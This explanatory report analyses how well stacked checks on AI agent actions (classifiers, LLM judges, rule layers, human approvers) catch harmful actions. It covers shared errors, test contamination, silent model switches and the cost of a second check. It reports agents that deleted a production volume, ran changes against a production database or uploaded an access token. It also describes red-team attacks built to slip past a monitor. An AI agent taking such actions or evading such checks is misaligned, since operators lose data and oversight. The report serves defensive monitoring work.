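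When an agent delegates work to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so actions the user didn't approve can also appear to have the user's approval. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier on the instruction before the second agent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote.

### Giving a check its own facts

Claude Code now gives the classifier some facts that its restricted input used to leave out. For example, "git reset --hard" is harmless in a folder where all changes are saved in version control, but it can destroy uncommitted work, and the text of the command doesn't show whether there is any. Claude Code therefore runs "git status" itself before such commands and tells the classifier whether the folder contains uncommitted work. This check includes new files that version control doesn't yet track, even if the project's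 settings hide them. The classifier's input also includes whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted.

Claude Code fetches these facts itself, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. Anthropic added the facts while strengthening the classifier against attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted into real coding sessions. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic introduced new rules on handling data at the same time, and the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the added facts. The 7% is also a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier.

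An operator can do something similar for the mislabelled volume. Claude Code lets an operator's own script attach a note to a tool result, and the classifier reads the note as information from the application. A script could look up when the volume was last written to and report that time. It should pass on only the time, because copying text from the tool result would again let injected instructions reach the classifier.

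The classifier sometimes blocks by default when a fact is missing. Suppose an agent proposes deleting a folder whose path is stored in a variable, and the conversation never shows the variable's value. The classifier can't identify the folder, so it blocks the command until the agent writes out the path or the user names it. If the deletion is harmless, the block adds one retry, but allowing the command could delete the wrong folder.

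### Shared training examples and labels

Many checks are guard models, which developers train to classify prompts, answers or actions as safe or unsafe. Two guards trained on the same labels can learn the same mistake. Random labelling errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but a consistent error, such as labelling every deletion through an API harmless, leads both guards to learn the same wrong rule.

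One source of shared errors is distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher". In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) had one guard, Llama Guard 3, label about 97,000 prompts from public datasets. They then used the labelled prompts to train students of several designs, from simple word-based classifiers to small language models. An operator who used two of these students as separate checks would depend on the same teacher for both, even if their designs were quite different. The researchers overrode some of the teacher's labels, for example where a prompt came from a collection that contains only harmful prompts.

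*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passes on a teacher model's errors disproportionately, and increasingly so as training relies more on the teacher. The finding concerns neural networks in general, but it suggests that two models distilled from the same guard could be more alike in their misses than in their correct answers.

Guards built by unconnected teams may also share training examples. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained guards on two popular datasets, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, and Cruz Filho and colleagues also used WildGuardMix. In the first study, the model DeepSeek-R1 received each example with its dataset label and then wrote an explanation. Where the label was wrong, R1 had to justify the wrong answer, and the guards were then trained on that justification.

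Harmful agent actions are rare in real logs, so developers often generate examples. *UniGuard* (2026) presents a guard trained partly on generated records of agents at work, and warns that these records may carry the biases of the generating model and the source datasets. If two developers use the same generator, both guards will lack training examples of the kinds of harm it never produces.

Two checks with shared sources don't necessarily miss the same cases, but an operator can ask vendors which datasets, teacher models and generators they used. The operator's own logs can also be a shared source. Suppose a company trains a classifier on past approvals, labeling every approved action harmless, and puts some of those approvals into an LLM judge's prompt as examples. Both checks can then inherit mistakes from approvals that employees gave without looking. A rule written directly from the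 company's policy doesn't inherit those mistakes unless someone later adjusts it to fit the same log.

### Shared test sets

A test can only reveal a shared mistake if its labels don't contain the same mistake. Suppose 5% of harmful actions are deletions through an API, and these are all labelled harmless in the training data. Two guards that learn those labels perfectly will both miss that 5%. If the test labels come from the same source, both guards will score 100%, whether tested separately or as a pair.

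Cruz Filho and colleagues therefore used test labels that didn't come from the teacher, and removed training prompts that also appeared in the test. But they took their 600 harmless test prompts from some of the same datasets as the training prompts, so those test prompts still reflect the same datasets' criteria for what counts as harmless.

Other developers train on public test material. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that the security company Sangfor added samples from public safety benchmarks to its guard's training data. High scores on those benchmarks would then be weak evidence of how well the guard handles new threats. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B had the best result on 1,300 public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on 145 new ones. The study suggests that the guard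 was too closely fitted to public benchmarks or had seen some of them in training. The new prompts were also less openly harmful, which probably explains part of the drop. An operator who picks two guards for their scores on the same public prompts could get two that both fail on subtler requests.

Test sets also differ in what they count as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two common ones, ToxicChat and OpenAIModeration, as much more permissive than others. Two guards tuned to pass a permissive test may both allow borderline cases that the operator's policy forbids. Qwen3Guard labels borderline cases "controversial", and users can treat them as safe or unsafe.

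Test data can also reveal the correct answers, and the human-written descriptions in Yang's collections often did. On the collection of cloud-related actions, a DeepSeek judge missed seven of 87 harmful actions without the description and none with it, counting referrals to a person as misses. The description made no real difference on the other collection where Yang tried this. On the cloud collection, any pair that included the judge with the description would have had a joint miss rate of zero, however bad the other check was.

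In production, the agent often writes the description of its action itself and may be wrong, as the PocketOS agent was about staging. A judge that learned to rely on descriptions in testing could then be misled. Claude Code removes the agent's descriptions from its tool calls before the classifier reads the calls, and an operator should remove descriptions from the test cases too.

The best protection is a test set that the builders of the checks never see. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of attacks and kept another back. On the second set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to these attacks, the result is better evidence of a general improvement than a gain on the first set. To test two checks this way, an operator would have to hide the test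 cases from the builders of both, and include harmless actions so that a check can't pass by blocking everything.

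## Why does it matter when each check is updated?

Suppose the refund shop moves its rule layer and its judge to separate servers, but the software team still ships both in one monthly package. The June package adds a function that misreads dollars as cents, so a $1,500 refund reaches both checks as $15. The rule layer allows it because $15 is below the $200 limit, and the judge allows it because the amount looks trivial. Both checks worked in May, but the June package makes them fail at the same time.

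How often both checks are faulty at the same time depends partly on each check's deploy cadence, meaning when and how often somebody changes its code, rules, model or settings in production. This is less likely to happen if the two checks are changed on different days.

### What counts as a release

Any change that can alter a check's verdicts is a release, even if nobody at the company calls it one.

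| What changes | How the change could break a check |
|---|---|
| Code | The program treats an empty answer from the judge as "allow" |
| Rules | A typing error stops a pattern from matching deletion commands |
| Prompt | A sentence meant to relax the judge about test volumes relaxes it about all volumes |
| Threshold | Somebody types an extra zero, and the refund limit becomes $2,000 |
| Data the check reads | A new policy record arrives with blank fields |
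| Underlying model | The operator moves the judge to a newer model that misses more harmful actions |
| Provider's silent change | The provider answers with a different model from the one the operator requested |

Companies often release code cautiously and everything else quickly, but Hochstein (2025) says in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* that configuration changes are scarier than code changes, and that data changes are the scariest.

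If two judges run on one provider's models, an unannounced change by the provider can affect both on the same day. This has the same effect as updating both at once, except that the operator didn't schedule it.

### How much a joint release adds

Let f be the share of releases that make a check faulty, d the number of days a fault lasts, and T the number of days between releases. For joint releases, let s be the share that break both checks. The share of time during which both checks are faulty is then:

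separate releases: (f × d / T)²

joint releases: s × d / T

Suppose each check gets one release every 30 days, 2% of releases carry a fault, and each fault lasts three days. Each check is then faulty 0.02 × 3/30, or 0.2%, of the time. If the two checks' releases are independent, both are faulty 0.2% × 0.2%, or 0.0004%, of the time. If the operator releases them together and 0.5% of joint releases break both, both are faulty 0.005 × 3/30, or 0.05%, of the time, which is 125 times as often.

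| Release schedule | Both checks faulty | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Always two weeks apart | Never | None |
| Unrelated dates | 0.0004% of the time | 2 minutes |
| Same day, with unrelated faults | 0.004% | 21 minutes |
| Same day, and 0.5% of releases break both | 0.05% | 4.4 hours |

Releasing both checks on the same day accounts for a factor of 10, and faults that the checks share account for the remaining factor of 12.5. An operator who must release them together can therefore still gain a lot by keeping the checks' code and rules separate.

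The percentages are invented, and the model is simplified. In it, every fault starts on the day of the release and lasts exactly three days, and checks released separately have no faults in common. If faults lasted six days, the overlap would double for joint releases and quadruple for unrelated ones, so the ratio would fall to about 62.

The 4.4 hours are an average over many years. With these figures, an operator would have one three-day period with both checks broken about every 16 years. Such periods matter more when the checks are otherwise good, because they then account for a larger share of the remaining risk. Suppose a faulty check allows everything, and two working checks each miss 10% of harmful actions independently. Joint releases then raise the pair's average miss rate only from 1.04% to 1.08%. If each working check misses just 1%, joint releases more than quadruple the average,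 from about 0.014% to 0.063%.

### Three changes that spread within minutes

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it released a file of new detection patterns that crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the Falcon software itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company released detection patterns without these stages, and customers could not delay them.

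Running an older version didn't protect customers if that version already contained the fault, which had been in Falcon since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), part of the software supplied 20 values where its definition specified 21. Nothing used the 21st value until the July patterns did. The tests had accepted any value in that position, and the program that validated each new file was also written for 21 values. CrowdStrike responded by sending new patterns to a small group first and then to successively larger groups, with a wait after each step. Customers can now also choose when and where to install them.

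Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 started in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to a Google Cloud service is authorized and within its quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a Google customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report. Google had added code for extra quota checks on 29 May and rolled it out region by region without trouble, because the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change. Two weeks later, a change of that kind was made with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's databases copied it around the world "within seconds", and Service Control crashed in every region.

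Google's engineers switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. The new code had no switch for turning it on region by region. Google promised to require such switches for changes to critical programs and to copy data in steps that leave time to spot problems. It also wants Service Control to let requests through when a check malfunctions, which may suit quotas but not irreversible actions.

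The third outage hit Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, on 18 November 2025. Its bot detector scores how likely each request is to come from a person, using a file that Cloudflare regenerated every five minutes and sent to its whole network. A change to database permissions made the query behind that file return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 traits of web traffic, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first failures.

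Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time, and the file broke both. The new version returned errors. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many human visitors too. Two copies of a check that run on different software versions can likewise both fail if they load the same file at the same moment.

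Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company tested software on its own employees' traffic before releasing it in stages, but sent configuration changes to 90% of its servers within seconds. A second outage followed on 5 December, when an urgent change to protect customers from a newly found security flaw stopped traffic to 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare promised to stage configuration changes as it did software, and *Code Orange* (2026) announced that the work was complete. In most cases, Cloudflare now releases such changes gradually and reverses them automatically if problems appear. Where possible, a server that can't read a new file keeps using the old one.

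These outages undermine the overlap model's assumption that a faulty update causes failures soon after it is installed. The fault at CrowdStrike lay dormant for nearly five months and the one at Google for two weeks before new data triggered them. Two checks that use the same software library could therefore adopt a faulty version months apart and still fail together when the triggering data arrives. The outages don't show how often releases break checks, because changes that go well get no post-mortem.

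The three faults were also easy to notice because computers crashed or websites returned errors. When a check on an agent starts allowing too much, everything appears to run smoothly and nobody complains, so the fault may last longer than three days.

### When the model behind a judge changes

Yang found a silent model change while measuring the independence of checks on agent actions. One judge was meant to be Claude Opus 5, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of its 112 batches of actions. The verdicts alone would not have revealed the switches. Twelve followed a refusal by the requested model, and two left other traces in the transcript. The remaining 36 were visible only in the field of each call's record that names the responding model.

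The switches were more common in the collection about cloud systems, where Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions, compared with 32% in the collection used to tune the rule layer. The rule layer missed more than half of the harmful cloud actions, so a stack would have relied on its judge most in the collection where the model Yang had requested was used least often. Yang draws no conclusion about why the switches happened.

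The change did no visible harm to this pair of checks, since the rule layer's misses were almost uncorrelated with those of either Opus version. Two judges would be more vulnerable to such a change. An operator who had chosen Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as separate checks would have been asking the same model twice in those 50 batches.

A general model name can hide a change too. Yang requested "deepseek-chat" 1,638 times, and each time a model called deepseek-v4-flash answered. The miss rate was almost the same as in an earlier run, whose model version nobody had recorded, but the false positive rate fell from 8.5% to 3.3%. An operator who monitored only misses would not have noticed the difference. The wording of the prompts may also have differed between the two runs, so the new model may not explain the whole drop.

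Sonnet's results moved much further. The counts below treat a referral to a person as a catch:

| Run | Version of Sonnet | Misses out of 560 | False positives out of 379 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier run | 4.6, according to Yang's notes | 38 | 6 |
| Later run with a fixed version | 4.6, confirmed on every call | 21 | 76 |
| Main run | 5 | 95 | 4 |

Yang attributes most of the 95 misses to the newer version, which is plausible because both runs with Sonnet 4.6 had far fewer. But the version can't explain why false positives jumped between the two runs of Sonnet 4.6, which differed in how the judge received the actions. Opus 4.8 also went from 48 misses to 72 between the same two runs. A change of prompt or batch size can therefore matter as much as a change of model, and an operator should treat both kinds of change as releases.

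The correlations changed less than the error rates. In the run with fixed versions, pairs of judges were again equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks by the strict count, and a rule layer with one judge was equivalent to about two. If this holds elsewhere, an operator has to remeasure error rates after every release but can rely on an estimate of independence for longer.

### Staggering releases and what it costs

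The simplest precaution is to update the two checks at different times, with a gap longer than the operator usually needs to discover a fault. If that takes three days, a week is enough. But if a fault goes unnoticed for a month, a one-week gap means the second check is updated while the first is still faulty, so testing each check daily on a set of known harmful actions may help more than a longer gap.

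Staggering updates delays repairs, and under the veto rule it delays them longer for false positives than for misses when both checks make the same mistake. Suppose customers discover a phrase that gets undeserved refunds past both of the shop's checks. Repairing one check stops the fraud immediately, so the other can be repaired at its next scheduled update. But if both checks wrongly block the same legitimate refund, the customer has to wait until the second check is updated too.

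A check that is updated late will also block new kinds of legitimate work. Suppose the shop starts offering refunds as store credit, but its rule layer allows only refunds to cards. The team updates the judge's prompt on the first day and the rule layer two weeks later. If customers request 30 store-credit refunds a day, the rule layer wrongly blocks 420 of them. The shop can avoid this by updating both checks, one after the other, before launching the new option.

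A trial on a small share of traffic, which engineers call a canary release, reveals wrongly blocked actions much better than missed harmful ones. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 checked actions a day, one of which is harmful, and a new version of the judge handles 5% of them for two days, or 100 actions in total. If the new version wrongly blocks 20% of harmless actions, it will block about 20 in the trial, and somebody will notice. But there is only about a 10% chance that the 100 actions include a harmful one, so the trial is almost no help in measuring misses. To measure those, the operator needs to test the new version on stored harmful actions. Out of 100 such actions, a judge as lenient as Sonnet 5 would miss about 17, and one like the fixed Sonnet 4.6 would miss about four.

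During a trial, the old version of a check should still be able to block actions, so that a lenient new version can't let an irreversible one through. This causes extra false positives while both versions run. Even a careful trial reveals only the faults that its traffic triggers, as Google's region-by-region rollout showed.

Pinning a judge means requesting an exact model version instead of a general name. In Yang's run with pinned versions, the requested model answered every call. The operator should still record which model responded and hold the action if it wasn't the one requested, because a silent switch would undo the staggering. Pinning also means missing the provider's improvements. Providers eventually retire old models, so pinning only postpones a change, but it lets the operator choose a date when the other check isn't changing.

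Emergencies make all of these practices harder to follow. Cloudflare had good reason to update quickly, since attackers change their methods quickly, but it concluded that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. An operator can keep a fast route for urgent repairs and allow only one check to use it at a time. If the repair breaks that check, the other still works as before.

Different people should approve updates to the two checks, because one person who misunderstands the refund policy could approve the same mistake in both, a month apart. At the refund shop, the head of software could approve changes to the judge and the head of finance could approve changes to the rule layer. This takes time from a second person, who has to understand the rules well enough to reject a bad change.

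## When is a second check worth its cost, and how can that be measured?

An operator should add a check if the losses it prevents are larger than the cost of the harmless work it delays and blocks. Averaged over the actions it reviews, that means:

p × m × L > (1 − p) × f × c + d

On the left, p is the chance that an action is harmful, m is the share of harmful actions that only the new check catches, and L is the loss if a harmful action runs. On the right, f is the share of harmless actions that only the new check blocks, c is the cost of each such block, and d is the cost of running the check and waiting for it.

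Both m and f count only what the new check adds. In Yang's data, for example, the rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each flagged 6.9% of harmless actions, but both flagged some of the same ones, so adding either check to the other gives an f of only 4.5%.

### Working through the rule

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful action causes $1 million in losses. In Anthropic's tester study, people caught 6 of 1,053 dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, so m was 0.57%. Adding a human approver with that catch rate would prevent losses of about $6 per action. A check that catches a further 10% of harmful actions would prevent losses of $100 per action.

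The costs below are invented. Each check wrongly blocks 3% of harmless actions, and each wrong block costs $20, for an average of $0.60 per harmless action. Running the automated check adds $0.01 per action, while the approver adds $2 by spending two minutes at $60 an hour.

| Check and assumptions | Losses prevented per action | Cost per action | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check, m = 10% | $100 | $0.61 | Yes |
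| Same, but the loss is only $5,000 | $0.50 | $0.61 | No |
| Same, but each wrong block costs $5,000 | $100 | $150 | No |
| Human approver after the classifier, m = 0.57% | $5.70 | $2.60 | Yes |
| Same, but one action in 10,000 is harmful | $0.57 | $2.60 | No |
| Same, but waiting for an answer adds $8 | $5.70 | $10.60 | No |
| Human approver as the only check, m = 13.6% | $136 | $2.60 | Yes |

The automated check stays worthwhile over a wide range of assumptions. With the other figures unchanged, it pays for itself as long as at least about one action in 160,000 is harmful. For the approver, the minimum is about one in 2,200. The finding that the approver is worth the cost is also uncertain, because it rests on only six catches. The 95% confidence interval for the losses prevented runs from about $2 to $12, which includes the $2.60 cost.

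The last row shows that a check's value depends on which other checks are in place. Review by the same person is worth 24 times as much without a classifier. Yang's counts give similar comparisons for automated checks. Used alongside the Opus judge, the rule layer would prevent about $93 in losses per action and the Haiku judge about $54.

The cost of a wrong block varies at least as much. In Claude Code, a wrong block usually leads to one retry, which may cost a few cents, but one that holds up an overnight job until morning could cost hundreds of dollars. The formula also holds only if a blocked action stays blocked. If the agent gets the same harmful result by another route a third of the time, the check's value falls by a third.

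### Measuring what a check adds

An operator can calculate the product of p and m without knowing either value separately, by directly counting the harmful actions that only the new check flags and dividing by the total number of actions checked.

To do this without disrupting anyone's work, the operator can first run the new check silently, so that it records a verdict on every real action but can't block any. After 20,000 actions, a check with the example's error rates would have flagged about 600 harmless actions that the existing check allowed, which is enough to estimate f. It would also have flagged about two harmful ones, though there is a 14% chance that it would have flagged none. The operator should arrange for someone to hold any flagged action that could be catastrophic, such as deleting a database.

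Both checks should give a verdict on every action, including those the other has already blocked. If the second check sees only the actions that the first allowed, the operator can count what the second adds but can't tell whether it would also have blocked everything the first did, making the first redundant. The log should record "block" separately from "refer to a person", because Yang's conclusions changed depending on how referrals were counted.

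Someone then has to decide which of the flagged actions were harmful. If there are too many to review, a random sample is enough. The reviewers shouldn't know which check flagged an action, and they need a written definition of harm, because people disagree about it more than one might expect. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools by how far their effects can be undone. When one of the two researchers later reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 matched the original list. Part of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might already have seen a change and who could reverse it.

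Approval policies can also be tested on old logs. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded benchmark runs through two policies. The simpler one handled each call according to whether it read or wrote data. The other also tracked the session and asked for approval before the agent sent anything to an unlisted destination after reading data. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the harmful action was identifiable, the simpler policy would have stopped 18 of those actions, and the session-tracking policy would have stopped all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the session-tracking policy asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler one.

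That is close to the comparison an operator wants, but all 11 extra catches came from treating a web request as a possible leak, and the runs came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither a replay nor a silent trial can show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

Real harmful actions are so rare that the operator also has to insert known harmful ones as tests. The system that executes actions filters out these tests, but the checks receive nothing that distinguishes them from real requests. The operator's own incidents are good templates. For example, Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that tried to run changes against a production database and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster.

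Testing human approvers may change how they behave. If harmful requests are normally one in 1,000, inserting one test a day among 50 requests makes them about 20 times as common, which probably keeps approvers more alert. An operator who measures the catch rate this way should therefore keep inserting tests afterwards, or that rate may no longer apply.

### How many harmful cases are enough

Suppose two checks are tested on 3,000 harmful actions and no action gets past both. If the true joint miss rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.1%. The test therefore shows only that the joint miss rate is below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. In general, zero misses in n cases gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. A single joint miss in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

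Yang had a smaller version of this problem. In one of the three collections, no harmful action got past both the rule layer and any of the judges, but that collection had only 129 harmful actions. The upper limit on the rate of such misses is therefore about 2.3%, and Yang reports only a lower bound on how much protection each pairing of the rule layer with a judge gives.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 3,000 actions are 30 commands, each worded in 100 ways, and the checks respond the same way to every wording of a command, the test contains only 30 independent cases and the limit is nearly 10%.

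Few operators could collect 3,000 real cases of harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, they would need three million checked actions and a way to recognize the harmful ones. That would take 300 days for a company that checks 10,000 actions a day, and more than 160 years for one that checks 50.

Deciding whether to add a check takes far less evidence than proving that the stack is safe. In the example, the automated check pays for itself if it catches 0.06% of harmful actions that the existing check misses. One added catch in 80 representative test cases would be enough to show that it does, at 95% confidence. Showing that the check is not worth its cost is much harder. The extra cloud rules that Yang tested caught nothing new in 560 harmful actions, but that result is still consistent with an m of up to about 0.5%, which would be worth $5 per action. For a cheap check, uncertainty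 about p and L will usually matter more than uncertainty about m.

### What synthetic cases leave out

Real test cases are scarce because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to capture and label it. Anthropic had 52, and its classifier missed 17% of them, compared with 5.7% of the synthetic attempts to send out private data.

The gap affects the value of a second check, which can catch only what the first one misses. At the example's p and L, a perfect second check would prevent $170 in losses per action if the classifier misses 17%, but only $57 if it misses 5.7%. An operator relying on the synthetic figure of 5.7% could reject a check that was worth its cost.

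The two test sets covered different harms, so the difference in their results isn't due only to one using real cases and the other synthetic ones. Still, most of the misses on real cases involved misread consent, and a synthetic command to upload a password file has no earlier approval to misread. Synthetic cases are also limited to the dangers their writers think of.

Synthetic cases can be too hard as well. Anthropic describes Apollo's attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so an operator can't always correct a synthetic miss rate upwards. It is better to report results separately for real incidents, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks, and to see whether they lead to the same decision.

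### Cheaper ways to reduce the same loss

An operator can also spend the money on making harmful actions rarer, which lowers p, or less damaging, which lowers L, so the same formula applies.

| Alternative | What it changes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | Lowers L for deletions | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
| Separate backups | Lower L for lost data | The copy is old, or nobody has tested restoring it |
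| Narrower credentials | Lower p | The agent needs the dangerous permission for its work |
| Spending limits | Lower L for payments | Small losses continue unnoticed for weeks |
| Dry runs | Raise the catch rate of an existing check | Nobody reads the preview |
| Second check on irreversible actions only | Lowers total costs | Something classifies an action wrongly |

If deletions are delayed so that they can be undone, a human approver may no longer be worth the cost. Suppose people notice 90% of wrong deletions in time, and each undone deletion still costs $10,000 in disruption. The average loss from a harmful deletion falls from $1 million to $109,000. The approver then prevents an average of only $0.62 in losses per deletion but costs $2.60. The automated check is still worthwhile because it prevents an average of $10.90 per deletion.

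Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour window for undoing a deletion, so a volume deleted on Friday evening is permanently lost on Sunday evening, before many companies would notice. The delay also has to apply to every deletion request. In code published by Abdelwahab, Railway's software deleted a volume immediately if the request lacked certain details, such as the user. Railway may have changed this since, but an operator should test what happens to an incomplete request.

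Separate backups still help when nobody notices the deletion for a week. Their main weakness is that they can be out of date. At PocketOS, the newest copy Crane could find himself was three months old.

Narrower credentials block an action without anyone having to judge it. If PocketOS's token had worked only for web domains, the deletion would have failed regardless of the agent's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Gusto sends its agents' requests to outside tools through a proxy that restricts permissions before the classifier reviews anything. The drawback is similar to a false positive, because someone has to grant a new permission whenever legitimate work needs one.

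A spending limit can make a second check unnecessary for small payments. If the most an agent can lose is $1,000, the automated check in the example prevents $0.10 in losses per payment but costs $0.61. Payments above the limit can go to the second check. Waghmare and Sufi similarly suggest a pre-approved budget for actions that the operator can reverse at a known cost.

A dry run shows what an action would do without carrying it out. Abdelwahab describes how Railway's dashboard collects proposed changes and lets the user review them together before any take effect. Other designs also show whether or how an action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) works out the steps to reverse an action and shows them to the approver first. *Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that operate ordinary software through its screens, marks effects that the agent can't undo, so that users don't expect an undo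 button to reverse them. Neither design helps if approvers accept the preview without reading it, as they do with prompts.

### A second check for the irreversible few

In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, a million calls would include 8,000 irreversible ones. A human approver at $2.60 per call would cost $2.6 million to review every call, but $20,800 to review only the irreversible ones. If those 8,000 carry all the risk of a million-dollar loss, and one in 1,000 of them is harmful, the approver prevents about $45,600 in losses either way. Review is therefore worth its cost when limited to the irreversible calls, but reviewing everything would cost far more than it saves.

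Several research systems already add a check before irreversible actions. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) holds reversible changes in a buffer until they succeed, and sends only irreversible calls through an approval procedure. *MemTX* (2026) blocks an irreversible call while the facts behind it are still provisional. A refund, for example, has to wait until the agent has confirmed that the customer qualifies.

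These savings depend on recognizing the irreversible calls. Many toolmakers label their tools, for example as "read-only" or "destructive", under a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Waghmare and Sufi compared such labels with their own ratings. Of the 98 tools they rated irreversible, 14 would have run without approval under the makers' labels. Their ratings are drafts, so they may have misrated some of the 14, but an operator should still treat an unknown tool as irreversible until someone has examined it, as Waghmare and Sufi do.

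The classification also has to account for the tool's arguments and the environment it runs in. In tests, closing a browser tab destroyed unsaved text in some editors, while others restored it fully.

### What research on undo has found

Tools for undoing agents' mistakes are popular, but they often fail or only partly work. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examines 128 public reports of people using a recovery feature in real work with agents. The run recovered fully in 19 cases and partly in 54, while 45 attempts failed and the rest were unclear. Rollback, which returns files or settings to an earlier state, worked fully in one of 15 reports. One user lost his own unsaved work when he undid an agent's bad edit. Another found that the undo command reversed the main agent's edits but not those of the agents it had delegated work to.

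The study is good evidence of how recovery fails, but its figures aren't failure rates and are weak evidence of how often it fails. Most of the reports are complaints in public issue trackers, and few people file a complaint when undo works. LLMs also did the initial classification, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced one of those failures in controlled tests. After an agent edited a file and a colleague later changed another paragraph, restoring the original copy erased both changes in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes preserved the later work, but when both edits affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. They conclude that an undo command alone doesn't justify letting an agent act freely. The operator also needs the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested procedure and protection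 for later work, and the action must have no irreversible external effects.

Effects outside the operator's systems are harder still to undo. Software can sometimes *compensate* for them with a second action, such as a refund for a wrong charge. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, which still depends on each compensating action existing and succeeding. Hapuarachchi found no agent product in use that offers this for outside effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found some form of rollback in only 27.

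Agents can also make things worse while trying to recover. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an action succeeds but the confirmation is lost. Two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered in only 46.7% of those when the confirmation was lost. When the software simply tried again, 53% of the runs produced duplicate effects, such as a second charge.

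A second check might allow both charges, since each looks legitimate. The remedy was to attach an identifier to each request so the receiving service could ignore a repeat. On the three tasks whose services supported this, every competent run recovered without a duplicate. The identifiers made no difference where the service ignored them.

### Should two checks be mandatory?

Some losses don't fit the formula well. Nobody has a reliable p for an event that has never happened, and L may have no practical limit if an agent publishes medical records or destroys a company. Expected values are also better suited to someone who can average over many losses. A firm with $5 million in reserves can't absorb a $50 million loss, however rare. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive action, still recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system,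 because no snapshot covers them.

A mandatory rule also keeps the decision away from a team that is in a hurry and would estimate p and L to justify skipping the second check. It makes particular people answerable for the action, as NIST's dual authorization does. If a large transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the company can establish who approved it and what they knew.

The weakness of this argument is that requiring a second check doesn't ensure that it catches anything. The hospital rules in Westbrook and colleagues' study produced thousands of double-checks, of which 1% were independent. A very large L also doesn't show which check to buy. At a loss of $1 billion, the human approver in the example prevents an average of $5,700 in losses per action, which easily justifies the cost, but the automated check prevents $100,000. An unlimited loss would justify a third and a fourth approver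 too. A mandate would do more good if it applied only to actions that nobody can reverse and required the second check to catch a minimum share of inserted test actions that the first check misses.

Others would rather have one good check and put the remaining resources into recovery. Recovery works even when no check catches a harmful action, including in the difficult cases that two checks tend to miss together. It doesn't block harmless work, and it is much easier to test because an operator can practise restoring a database every week without waiting for a harmful action.

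In Hapuarachchi's reports, people who relied on undo often lost work anyway, but most of these reports concern undo features built into the agent's own software. PocketOS recovered its data through its hosting company, outside the agent's reach, and an operator can arrange and test the same protection in advance. For databases and files, one good check with tested recovery is therefore the better default, plus an inexpensive automated second check where measurements show it is worthwhile.

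Recovery helps much less once money has reached a fraudster or a customer's medical file is public. The operator can only prevent such actions or limit their size beforehand, so this is where a second check with a measured catch rate is easiest to justify.
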